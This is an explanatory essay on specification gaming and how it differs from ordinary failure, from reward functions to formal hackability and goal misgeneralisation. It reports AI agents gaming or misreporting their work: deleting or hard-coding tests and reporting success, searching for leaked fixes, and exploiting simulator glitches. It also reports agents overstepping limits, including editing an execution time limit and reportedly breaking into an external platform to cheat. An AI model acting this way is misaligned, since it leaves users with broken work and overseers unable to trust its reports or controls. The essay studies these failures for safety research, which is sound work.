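# Specification Gaming and Ordinary Failure: Satisfying an Objective While Defeating Its Purpose

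## Two ways to fail an objective

Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the stated objective of a task but defeats its purpose. Researchers usually contrast it with ordinary failure, in which a system doesn't meet the objective. Suppose a function that counts the days between two dates mishandles leap years, so it returns one day instead of two for 28 February to 1 March 2024. A test for this case fails. Two users each give the program to a different coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for a person, and ask for a repair that gets the tests passing. One agent rewrites the leap-year rule, gets it wrong again, and reports that the test still fails. The other deletes the test, so that no test fails, and reports success.

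Neither user has a working function, but the one whose test was deleted doesn't know it. Deleting the test is a stock example in the literature, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses it to introduce measurements of how readily language models exploit tests. The deletion would matter less if people checked the code in other ways, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the automated test suite as the only oversight.

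### Tests, rewards and agents

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author expects. Developers collect these tests into a suite and rerun it whenever the program changes. A suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Designers write the rule that computes this number, called the reward function, with some aim in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that training optimises the reward as implemented, rather than what the designer intended. In one of the book's examples, a drone collects its reward for coverage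 by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

*Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) separates a language-model agent into two parts, the language model and the harness. The language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text, and it never acts on its own. The harness is ordinary code that sends the model the task, carries out any action the reply requests, such as opening a file or running a command, adds the output to the history, and queries the model again. This loop continues until a reply requests no further action. An agent with permission to edit files can often edit the test files too, unless someone has locked them.

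To train a coding agent, Gui explains, developers usually take a public software project as it stood before a past repair and give the agent a description of the fault. They then run hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and reward the agent if its code passes. The method scales because no human has to judge the work. But passing the tests only approximates the real objective, a correct repair. Other known ways to earn the reward include modifying or deleting tests, writing special cases for the inputs that the tests use, and making the program exit early with a signal of success. Training reinforces any of these just as it would reinforce a real repair.

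Coding is only one example. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes most measures in machine learning as proxies for something people care about. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

### The definition and the boat race

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind gave a standard definition of the term: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then. Their notion of a specification includes the training environment as well as the reward function. More broadly, a specification is any explicit statement or measure of what a system should do, including a written task or a test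 suite. Its letter is what it literally demands, and its purpose is what the people who set it wanted it to achieve. Lawyers similarly distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit, since a person can comply with the words of a statute while frustrating the legislature's reason for passing it.

The best-known example of specification gaming is older than the definition. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game, however, awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and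 repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

An agent that steers badly, runs into the bank and collects few points also fails to finish the race. Its low score distinguishes it from the lagoon agent, which scores higher than people do. But the lagoon agent's score alone would not show that it had failed, because an excellent agent that raced as intended might get the same score, so someone has to watch the boat. Recognising gaming therefore requires checking both whether the agent met the stated objective and whether it achieved the objective's purpose, and an automated check covers only the first.

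Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a misspecified task rather than a flawed learning algorithm. In another of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. For someone who develops learning algorithms, this is arguably a good result, since the agent found a new way to achieve its objective. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in a game against Lee Sedol. Both are unexpected solutions that score well. People welcome only Move 37, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to distinguish between the two. If they are right, an observer cannot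 tell whether a behaviour is gaming without also knowing what the task was for.

### Four cases

Here the specification is the test suite exactly as the user supplied it, and the purpose is a function that counts days correctly. Code can satisfy both, only the specification, only the purpose, or neither, which gives four cases.

| | The function counts days correctly | The function still miscounts |
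|---|---|---|
| **The supplied tests pass** | **Success.** The agent corrects the leap-year rule, and every test passes. | **Letter without purpose.** The agent adds a line that returns 2 for the two dates in the test. The test passes, and other leap years remain wrong. |
| **The supplied tests do not all pass** | **Purpose served by departing from the letter.** One test wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. The agent writes a correct function, corrects the test and tells the user. | **Plain failure.** The agent rewrites the rule, gets it wrong again and reports that the test still fails. |

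The hard-coded answer leaves the tests unchanged. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang et al., Qwen Team, 2026) calls this visible-test overfitting, meaning that the code is specialised to the sample inputs and expected outputs the agent can see. The paper lists it separately from test-oracle tampering, in which the agent changes whatever determines correctness, such as the tests or their expected outputs. The deleted test from the opening example is tampering. Its place in the table is open to dispute because the test run now ends without a failure, but the suite the user supplied has not passed.

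The agent that corrects the 1900 test and the agent that cheats both edit a test file, and afterwards nothing fails. But the corrected test can still catch a wrong function, and the user is told about the change. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CheatBench*, a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, that measurements must distinguish such cases. An agent may repair inconsistent tests and openly disclose the repair, and looking up a published solution can be an ordinary service to a user. Whether an action is cheating depends on the assignment. Consulting an existing proof may be fine when somebody just wants the proof, but it is cheating in an interview that expects independent work, even if the agent has identical files in both cases.

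Agents game faulty tests less often when they have an honest alternative. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems whose tests rejected valid solutions or contained wrong data. In the baseline condition, agents hard-coded answers or modified test files in 23.6 percent of runs. The rate fell to 9.7 percent with a written policy against these practices, 15.0 percent with a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, and 5.3 percent with both. The models still solved about as many problems as before (52.5 percent against 50.6), counting correct solutions that the faulty tests rejected. Nine problems is a small sample, and Gomez treats the generalisation to other defects as suggestive. Still, the drop suggests that agents in the baseline condition did not game the tests merely because they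 were unable to do anything else.

Under Gomez's definition, any change to the test files is gaming, even if the submitted solution is correct, so the agent that repairs the 1900 test would count as a cheat. This rule is defensible because an agent that rewrites the checks on its own work whenever they look wrong leaves the user dependent on its judgement, which the checks were meant to prevent. But the rule classifies the act itself, so it will sometimes conflict with the DeepMind definition, which classifies behaviour by whether it achieves the intended outcome.

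Attempts to game an objective are also hard to place in the table, because it sorts results. Gui set up a test environment so that the known fix could not leak to the agent, but nearly every model searched for it anyway, typically after an honest effort had stalled. Such a run may end in ordinary failure, satisfying neither the letter nor the purpose of the objective, even though the agent spent part of it looking for the existing answer. Phan and colleagues label such an attempt as cheating whether or not it succeeds.

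### What a signature would have to do

The claim under examination is that a mismatch between an objective's letter and its purpose is a signature of specification gaming, meaning that it appears in every case of gaming and in no other case. Fever is not a signature of influenza in this sense, because other infections also cause it.

The first condition holds almost trivially under the 2020 definition, which makes the mismatch part of the term's meaning. It is in doubt only where researchers count cases the definition doesn't cover, such as unsuccessful attempts. The second condition is more difficult. A programmer who faithfully implements a mistaken requirement also produces software that meets its specification and defeats its purpose, but nobody would say that the software gamed anything. People who speak of gaming seem to mean also that a system arrived at the mismatch by searching,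 learning or planning. That process is much harder to observe than the mismatch itself, which is often visible, so the question is how far the mismatch is evidence of the process.

People who doubt that AI misbehaviour differs from buggy software and people who think it does both need a criterion for telling the two apart. Without one, the doubters can dismiss any observation, and the others can count every disappointing output as evidence. In July 2026, according to Rogero, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Gomez adds that the agents had met tasks that were impossible as configured. Some readers will see a broken evaluation that needs fixing like any other software, while others will see agents that pursued a score by whatever route they could find, and will not expect better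 configuration to be enough. More capable systems may fix ordinary failures, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

The evidence on that warning is mixed, and unsettled definitions may be part of the reason. In Rogero's survey, *ImpossibleBench* and a report by the coding-tool company Cursor both find that more capable models generally game more, though Claude models are an exception in *ImpossibleBench* and GPT models are an exception in the Cursor report. *SpecBench* finds the opposite. Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict, as Rogero suggests. But a study that counts every edited test file measures something different from one that counts every attempt to find an answer key, so the two could report different rates for the same model.

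## Ordinary software defects and wrong specifications

Programmers were faithfully implementing mistaken requirements long before anyone trained a coding agent, and software engineers have standard terms for the problem. In 1984, Barry Boehm distinguished verification from validation. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his question for verification as "am I building the product right?" and his question for validation as "am I building the right product?"

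His formal definitions, as quoted in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), are narrower than these questions. Verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the finished software to ensure that it complies with the software requirements. Read strictly, these definitions would let a program pass validation even if its requirements were a mistake. Only the informal question about the right product goes beyond the requirements to what people need.

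In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) define validation as assessing whether a system meets its users' real needs. They distinguish this from conformance to a specification, which describes one proposed solution and may contain its writers' mistakes. They call a system useful if it meets its actual goals and dependable if it is consistent with its specification. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and the code, and a precise enough specification should leave no room for disagreement about the result. Validation always involves human judgement because it compares a description with a need. Krakovna and colleagues similarly found no objective way to distinguish the flipped Lego block from Move 37.

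The usual definition of a software bug is an imperfection in a program that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) extends this definition to machine learning, where the imperfection may lie in the training data, the code developers write to build the model, or the underlying software library. In both versions, "required" could mean required by the specification or by the users' needs, and a program that faithfully follows a bad rule has a bug only in the second sense. In that sense a badly designed reward function is also a bug, so the published definition supports calling the circling boat in CoastRunners "just a bug". But the definition draws little on experience with reinforcement learning agents, since only one of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed tested reinforcement learning.

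### A log-out rule

Suppose a company wants to protect sessions that people leave open on shared computers. Its written rule is to log out any user after ten minutes without keyboard or mouse input. A programmer types an extra zero, and the program waits a hundred minutes. This is an implementation defect, because the program doesn't meet its specification. A test that simulates eleven minutes without input will expose it, and the tester doesn't need to know why the company wanted the rule.

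Another programmer implements the rule exactly. An employee starts a 25-minute training video, touches nothing, and is logged out after ten minutes, although they hadn't abandoned the session. The program follows its specification, but the specification is wrong, so this is a specification defect. Tests derived from the rule can't expose it, because even a test that simulated someone watching a video would treat the log-out as correct and pass. Someone has to think of the video case beforehand or complain about the log-out for the defect to be found.

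*Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defines a specification defect as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". In one of its examples, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. Hollander writes that probably nobody had considered that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. In another example, a military targeting device reset its coordinates after every battery change, as its programmers had intended, and soldiers called a fatal air strike on themselves.

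The program that ejects people from training videos satisfies its specification as written but defeats its purpose, as the circling boat does. Yet the program is not a case of specification gaming, so this mismatch alone can't identify one. Hollander similarly argues that the developers behind these defects were not reward hacking when they overlooked a situation, because it never occurred to them.

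The two cases differ more clearly in how each behaviour came about than in whether the specification called for it. The log-out rule required the harmful behaviour, and the boat's specification was its score, which favoured circling over racing.

### Search and selection

One way to narrow the definition is to require that a system found the behaviour by search or learning, rather than a programmer writing it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented and mostly told by the scientists involved. In one, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to let those units live, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. This behaviour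 fits the narrower definition because no programmer wrote an instruction to spare the enemy, but logging out the person watching the video does not, because a programmer wrote the line that does it.

This condition is not enough on its own, because systems also learn to do things badly. If a poorly trained boat steers into the bank, no programmer told it to, but this is still an ordinary failure. A second condition, that the process kept the behaviour because it scored well under the specification, would exclude this case.

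Specification gaming can occur without any understanding of the task or plan to cheat, as an evolved circuit in the collection shows. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps those that score well, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. Their score rewarded any measurable output, closeness to 25 kilohertz, and a steady rhythm. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was a radio receiver that used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were stable enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score.

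The second condition also helps distinguish accidents from gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which describes how to plant detectable exploits in test environments, notes that a less capable model may trigger a planted bug inadvertently. One such run doesn't show gaming. But in reinforcement learning, a model may well find an exploit by accident and then repeat it because it earned reward. If the behaviour grows more common during training and fades when it stops earning reward, that is evidence of selection.

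An experiment with the game Minecraft suggests that specification gaming depends on the system doing the searching as well as on the specification. Researchers at OpenAI trained agents to imitate videos of human players, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. The game had a glitch: a player who clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough would see the item appear without having crafted it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that had imitated a broad range of play learned this trick and failed to make even basic tools. An agent that had imitated only the opening minutes of games, when people consistently craft simple tools, avoided the trick. The researchers suggest that it already had a stronger habit of crafting properly, which leads to larger rewards later. A plain specification defect doesn't depend on who wrote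 the program, because every program that obeys the log-out rule ejects the viewer.

Even together, the two conditions may be too broad. Suppose somebody mislabels the wolves in a set of photographs as dogs. A classifier trained on them learns to call wolves dogs, and training keeps this behaviour because it matches the labels. Most people would blame the data rather than say the classifier had gamed anything. One could add a third condition, that the specification left an intended way of doing well and the system passed it over. This would exclude the classifier, because the mislabelled photographs left no such way. But it would also exclude hard-coded answers to tests that no correct program can pass, which Gomez counts as gaming.

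The conditions can also be too narrow. *The AI Scientist*, a system built from language models that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each execution. When one experiment ran over, the system edited the limit to four hours instead of speeding up the code. No process in that run had scored many alternatives and kept this one. If the edit is gaming, the search must have happened in the model's planning or its earlier training, and we can't tell which from the edit alone.

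### Flawed scores and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two broad categories. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent follows the scoring rules but produces a result nobody wanted. In the other, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, so the agent can use a glitch or an omission to bypass the challenge. Designers generally need to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

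Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between loose environments and flawed rewards is "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints jointly specify the task. In another StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in player, which was fairly competent, then took over their units, and the rewards went up. The researchers changed how the edge of the area worked, so Dharna and colleagues file the case under loose environments. They write that it would have gone under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving. The agents' behaviour would have been the same, so the category depends on which repair the researchers chose.

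The division therefore doesn't match the one between specification defects and implementation defects. Pezzè and Young treat "specification" and "implementation" as roles that the same document or program can play in turn. In a hide-and-seek experiment from the collection, agents pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the playing area. The simulator was supposed to have solid walls, so by that standard it had an implementation defect. But for the agents, the simulator was part of the specification, because it determined what they could do and what would follow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an agent that exploits a memory error in its own reward function, and argues that from the agent's point of view this is "not a bug" but how the environment works.

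Coding agents can encounter the same kind of defect. Gui notes that a badly prepared training environment can contain project history from after the agent's intended starting point. Even if the tests are good, an agent can find the known fix in that history instead of working it out.

Each of these cases involves a defect to fix and a process that found and exploited it. People who call such a case a bug and people who call it gaming may be describing different parts of the same event, but they would expect different things to happen once somebody fixed the defect.

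### After the correction

The company in the log-out example could add an exception for playing videos. The next complaint might come from someone reading a long document, but that problem existed before the correction. Correcting a reward function, however, changes which behaviour scores best, so further training may teach the agent an exploit it had never used before.

This happened in hide-and-seek, where the playing area at first had no boundary and the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Training then produced the building and blocking strategies they had hoped for, but the agents also learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. Seekers "surfed" on top of boxes to get over the hiders' forts, and hiders pushed ramps through the wall. Dharna and colleagues also say that StarCraft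 II agents left the controlled area after researchers repaired the shield exploit. This case is weaker, because the researcher who describes the behaviour places it in the first experiments without the extra rewards for intermediate progress, so it may not have followed the repair.

Other corrections seem to have worked:

- An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned rewards for unfamiliar screens and stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and it went on to explore the rest of the map.
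- A robot claw whose human judges saw it through one camera learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they say addressed the problem.
- A controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that had a different purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers took those coils out of its control and retrained it, and it succeeded without the strain.

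These reports show that a correction can stop a particular exploit, but not that the corrected objective had no others. In NetHack, a dungeon game, one agent never left the first level but appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40 percent of attempts, far more often than earlier methods. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters, and stayed there until a monster beside it looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit. The researchers suspect that theirs found it by exploring more effectively, which is the pattern that Krakovna and colleagues warned about.

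Removing an opportunity may not remove the tendency to look for it. Some models kept searching for a known repair after Gui had made it inaccessible.

Researchers disagree about how much improving the objective can help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) holds that exploitation of a misspecified reward is "in principle solvable" by improving the model that computes the reward, and treats interference with that computation as a separate problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that when every possible way of behaving is considered, an imperfect reward is safe only in trivial cases. The two positions are compatible, since an exactly right reward would leave nothing to exploit, and training may never find a loophole that exists in theory. But the proof means that a few successful corrections can't guarantee the next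 result.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how, in practice, designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, and edit the reward by hand. The paper proposes to automate this loop. In its method, people compare the agent's behaviour with that of a reference system, and an algorithm lowers the reward only where it was wrongly high. The process then repeats in case more corrections are needed.

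Hollander is fairly optimistic about such loops. He claims that repeated, automatic penalties for bad shortcuts will often generalise correctly, and that a system that keeps finding specification defects could mostly fix the boat race and the robot claw, though not deliberate deception. Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent unforeseen ones. Hollander's company sells verification tools, and the opposing argument draws on stories chosen because they were surprising. Neither side reports how often a corrected objective held up under further training, which would decide between them.

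## The distinction in formal terms

The proof by Skalse and colleagues rests on a definition that treats both the letter and the purpose of a task as reward functions. The letter becomes a proxy objective, which training optimises, and the purpose becomes an intended objective, which would express what people wanted. One can then compare how the two functions rank the same behaviours.

### Policies and expected returns

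A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a system might take in each situation it can meet. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same situation, and stochastic otherwise. The return of a single run is the sum of the rewards the system collects, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two runs of the same policy can have different returns, so researchers compare policies by expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

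Write P(A) for the expected return of policy A on the proxy and I(A) for its expected return on the intended objective. Skalse and colleagues call the two objectives hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that

P(B) > P(A) and I(B) < I(A).

Switching from A to B improves the proxy score but worsens the result by the intended measure. If the set contains no such pair, the objectives are unhackable. A proxy may miss differences that matter and still be unhackable, as long as it never ranks two policies in the wrong order.

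Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because switching to a choice of rooms with a higher proxy score never leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

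Small changes in what the owner wants can also make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen's value rises from 2 to 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

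Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if one objective gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all policies in the same order. Neither case is much use to a designer, because a system can learn nothing from a proxy that scores every policy the same, and a proxy that ranks all policies as the intended objective does is no longer an approximation.

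In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe if each policy must either always or never clean a given room, but not if policies can be random. Policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten, so its expected score is 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the intended objective. Policy B always cleans only the attic and scores 1 on both. Switching from A to B therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the score on the intended objective.

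The general result depends on expected return being linear in a policy's visit counts, which are the average number of times the policy performs each action in each situation, with later occasions discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action and adding the products gives the expected return. The counts also serve as coordinates that place each policy at a point in a space, and each objective has a constant slope across that space. If two objectives slope in different directions, then from any point with room around it, some step raises one and lowers the other. No such step exists if both slope in exactly the same direction or if one is flat, and these are the theorem's two exceptions.

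Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room to move in every direction. Considering a finite set of policies can help. Skalse and colleagues claimed that any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts allows an imperfect but informative proxy that is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The original condition fails for a set of two policies because two points always lie on a line, and along a line an objective can only rise, fall or stay level. A proxy for two policies therefore ranks them as the intended objective does, reverses that ranking or ranks them equally.

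The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists, and Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, or the reverse. A dishwashing robot's proxy would therefore be hackable because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though training for clean dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxy rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. Nearly every realistic proxy is hackable in the formal sense, so knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't help identify which systems will exploit their objective.

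### Three programs

The following coding example applies the definition, using invented numbers. Suppose an agent has three possible policies, each of which always delivers a different program. The proxy is the number of visible tests the program passes. The intended objective is the share of real inputs it handles correctly.

| Program (invented numbers) | Visible tests passed | Real inputs handled correctly |
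|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Program that memorises the tests | 10 of 10 | 5% |
| Abandoned attempt | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The abandoned attempt passes five fewer visible tests than the honest repair, and the share of inputs it works on is 50 percentage points lower. The memorising program passes two more visible tests than the honest repair, but the share of inputs it works on is 75 percentage points lower. In this example, ordinary failure lowers both scores, while gaming raises the test score and lowers the share of inputs that work. A user who sees only the visible tests would choose the worst program, so evaluators also run held-out tests that the agent has never seen.

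Because of linearity, even occasional gaming raises the average number of tests passed. An agent that delivers the honest repair nine times in ten and the memorising program otherwise passes 8.2 tests on average and handles 72.5 percent of inputs correctly. Training that rewards passing tests would favour this agent over one that is always honest.

The clear contrast between gaming and ordinary failure depends on comparing everything with the honest repair. Suppose instead that the baseline is the original code, which passes one test and works on 2 percent of inputs. The memorising program improves both scores, so the divergence that identified it as gaming disappears. Compared with the memorising program, the abandoned attempt passes seven fewer tests but works on more inputs, so the scores also diverge for an honest failure. If the agent could deliver only the honest repair or the abandoned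 attempt, the ten tests would be unhackable.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address this by choosing a base policy in advance as the point of comparison, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy to correlate with the intended reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower intended return than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes cases where the proxy was never reasonable. For example, if someone rewards a system for the exact opposite of what they want, the bad results don't count as hacking.

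One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. This proxy is sensible for typical human driving, where faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. The optimised cars blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The intended reward, in thousands, fell from -2.28 under the base policy to -57.38, while training directly on commute times raised it to -0.93. In their four other test environments, the proxy also correlated with the intended reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy left the intended reward below the base policy's.

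This definition matches common usage better than the stricter one, but it still requires choosing a base policy. The memorising program counts as hacking if the base is the honest repair, but not if it is the original code, because 5 percent is more than 2. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use a baseline of the second kind to separate harmful results from merely disappointing ones. They compare an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard the memorising program is a slight improvement, but the comparison leaves out the harm to a user who trusts ten passing tests, unless the intended objective includes that harm.

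### Conduct and the missing function

Hackability is a property of two objectives, an environment and a set of policies. It holds before anyone has trained a system, and it doesn't describe how a particular system came to behave as it does. Suppose a careful programmer fixes a failing test with a change that breaks an untested case, so that the program now passes nine tests and works on 60 percent of inputs. This program scores higher than the honest repair on the proxy and lower on the intended objective, as the memorising program does, but the programmer made an ordinary mistake. Classifying the memorising program as gaming and this one as an error requires facts about search and selection that the formula omits.

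Laidlaw and colleagues' definition partly includes them, because it applies only to policies that someone has optimised for the proxy. But optimisation can also produce ordinary failures. A system could learn a method that works on all ten tests but works badly elsewhere, even if it gave the tests no special attention.

Both definitions also assume that the intended objective exists as a function that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In the invented example, "80 percent of real inputs" assumes there is a list of the inputs that matter and a right answer to each. Marklund and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that designers could in principle specify their own preferences given enough time. Skalse and colleagues note that other scholars doubt whether reward functions can encode human values at all.

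The difficulty arose in an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. They had no true measure of a good answer, so they used a large reward model as the intended objective and a smaller one as the proxy. In their other environments, they also trained a system on the intended objective to see how well it could do. They skipped this step for the language model because they had found that the large reward model, too, "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". Their intended objective was therefore another proxy, although a more robust one. When nobody has written an objective down, a researcher may not have even a more robust proxy to compare with.

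### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Describing some failures also takes more than two objectives. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adapts a three-part division from earlier work at DeepMind. The ideal specification is the objective the designers have in mind. The design specification is the one they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same three levels more plainly as what the designer wants, what the designer specifies, and what the system does.

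Specification gaming, as in the boat race, arises from a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. In goal misgeneralisation, the gap is between the design specification and the one revealed by the system's behaviour. The system is trained on a correct objective but competently pursues a different one in new situations.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

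The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It often collected the coin anyway because the coin lay in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and checked more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident.

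The agent ended every level beside a wall, so Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was seeking the wall by letting it pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall". But a separate part of the system, which estimated future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, neither of which was in the reward function.

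Changing the training levels mostly fixed the problem without changing the reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in testing. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for their agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it satisfies neither the letter nor the purpose of its reward. Langosco and colleagues note that a system that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while one with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. In the table of four cases, the CoinRun agent belongs under plain failure, with the agent that gets the leap-year rule wrong again. Yet safety researchers treat goal misgeneralisation as an important form of misalignment, since a capable system with the wrong goal can do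 more damage than one that breaks down. Some failures that people call misalignment therefore involve no mismatch between letter and purpose, and a search for high scores with bad results would not find them.

Such a case differs from ordinary incompetence because the system keeps its skill. In another experiment that Shah and colleagues report, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. The agent got stuck and did nothing coherent when the researchers turned its view upside down. But when they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its negative rewards throughout.

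Langosco and colleagues tried to quantify this difference. They compared how probable a path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a device, a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move. In a simple grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong place came from an agent, against 0.0674 for paths that imitated a breakdown. The researchers had constructed these paths to represent each kind of failure, so the result shows that the method can work in a clear case. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

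Whether the CoinRun agent met its specification also depends on what the specification includes. If it includes the training environment, as Krakovna and colleagues hold, then training levels with every coin at the right-hand end were a flawed specification, and the agent did everything those levels could test. Shah and colleagues would reply that the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal. Both descriptions fit the experiment, and under either one the remedy is more varied levels.

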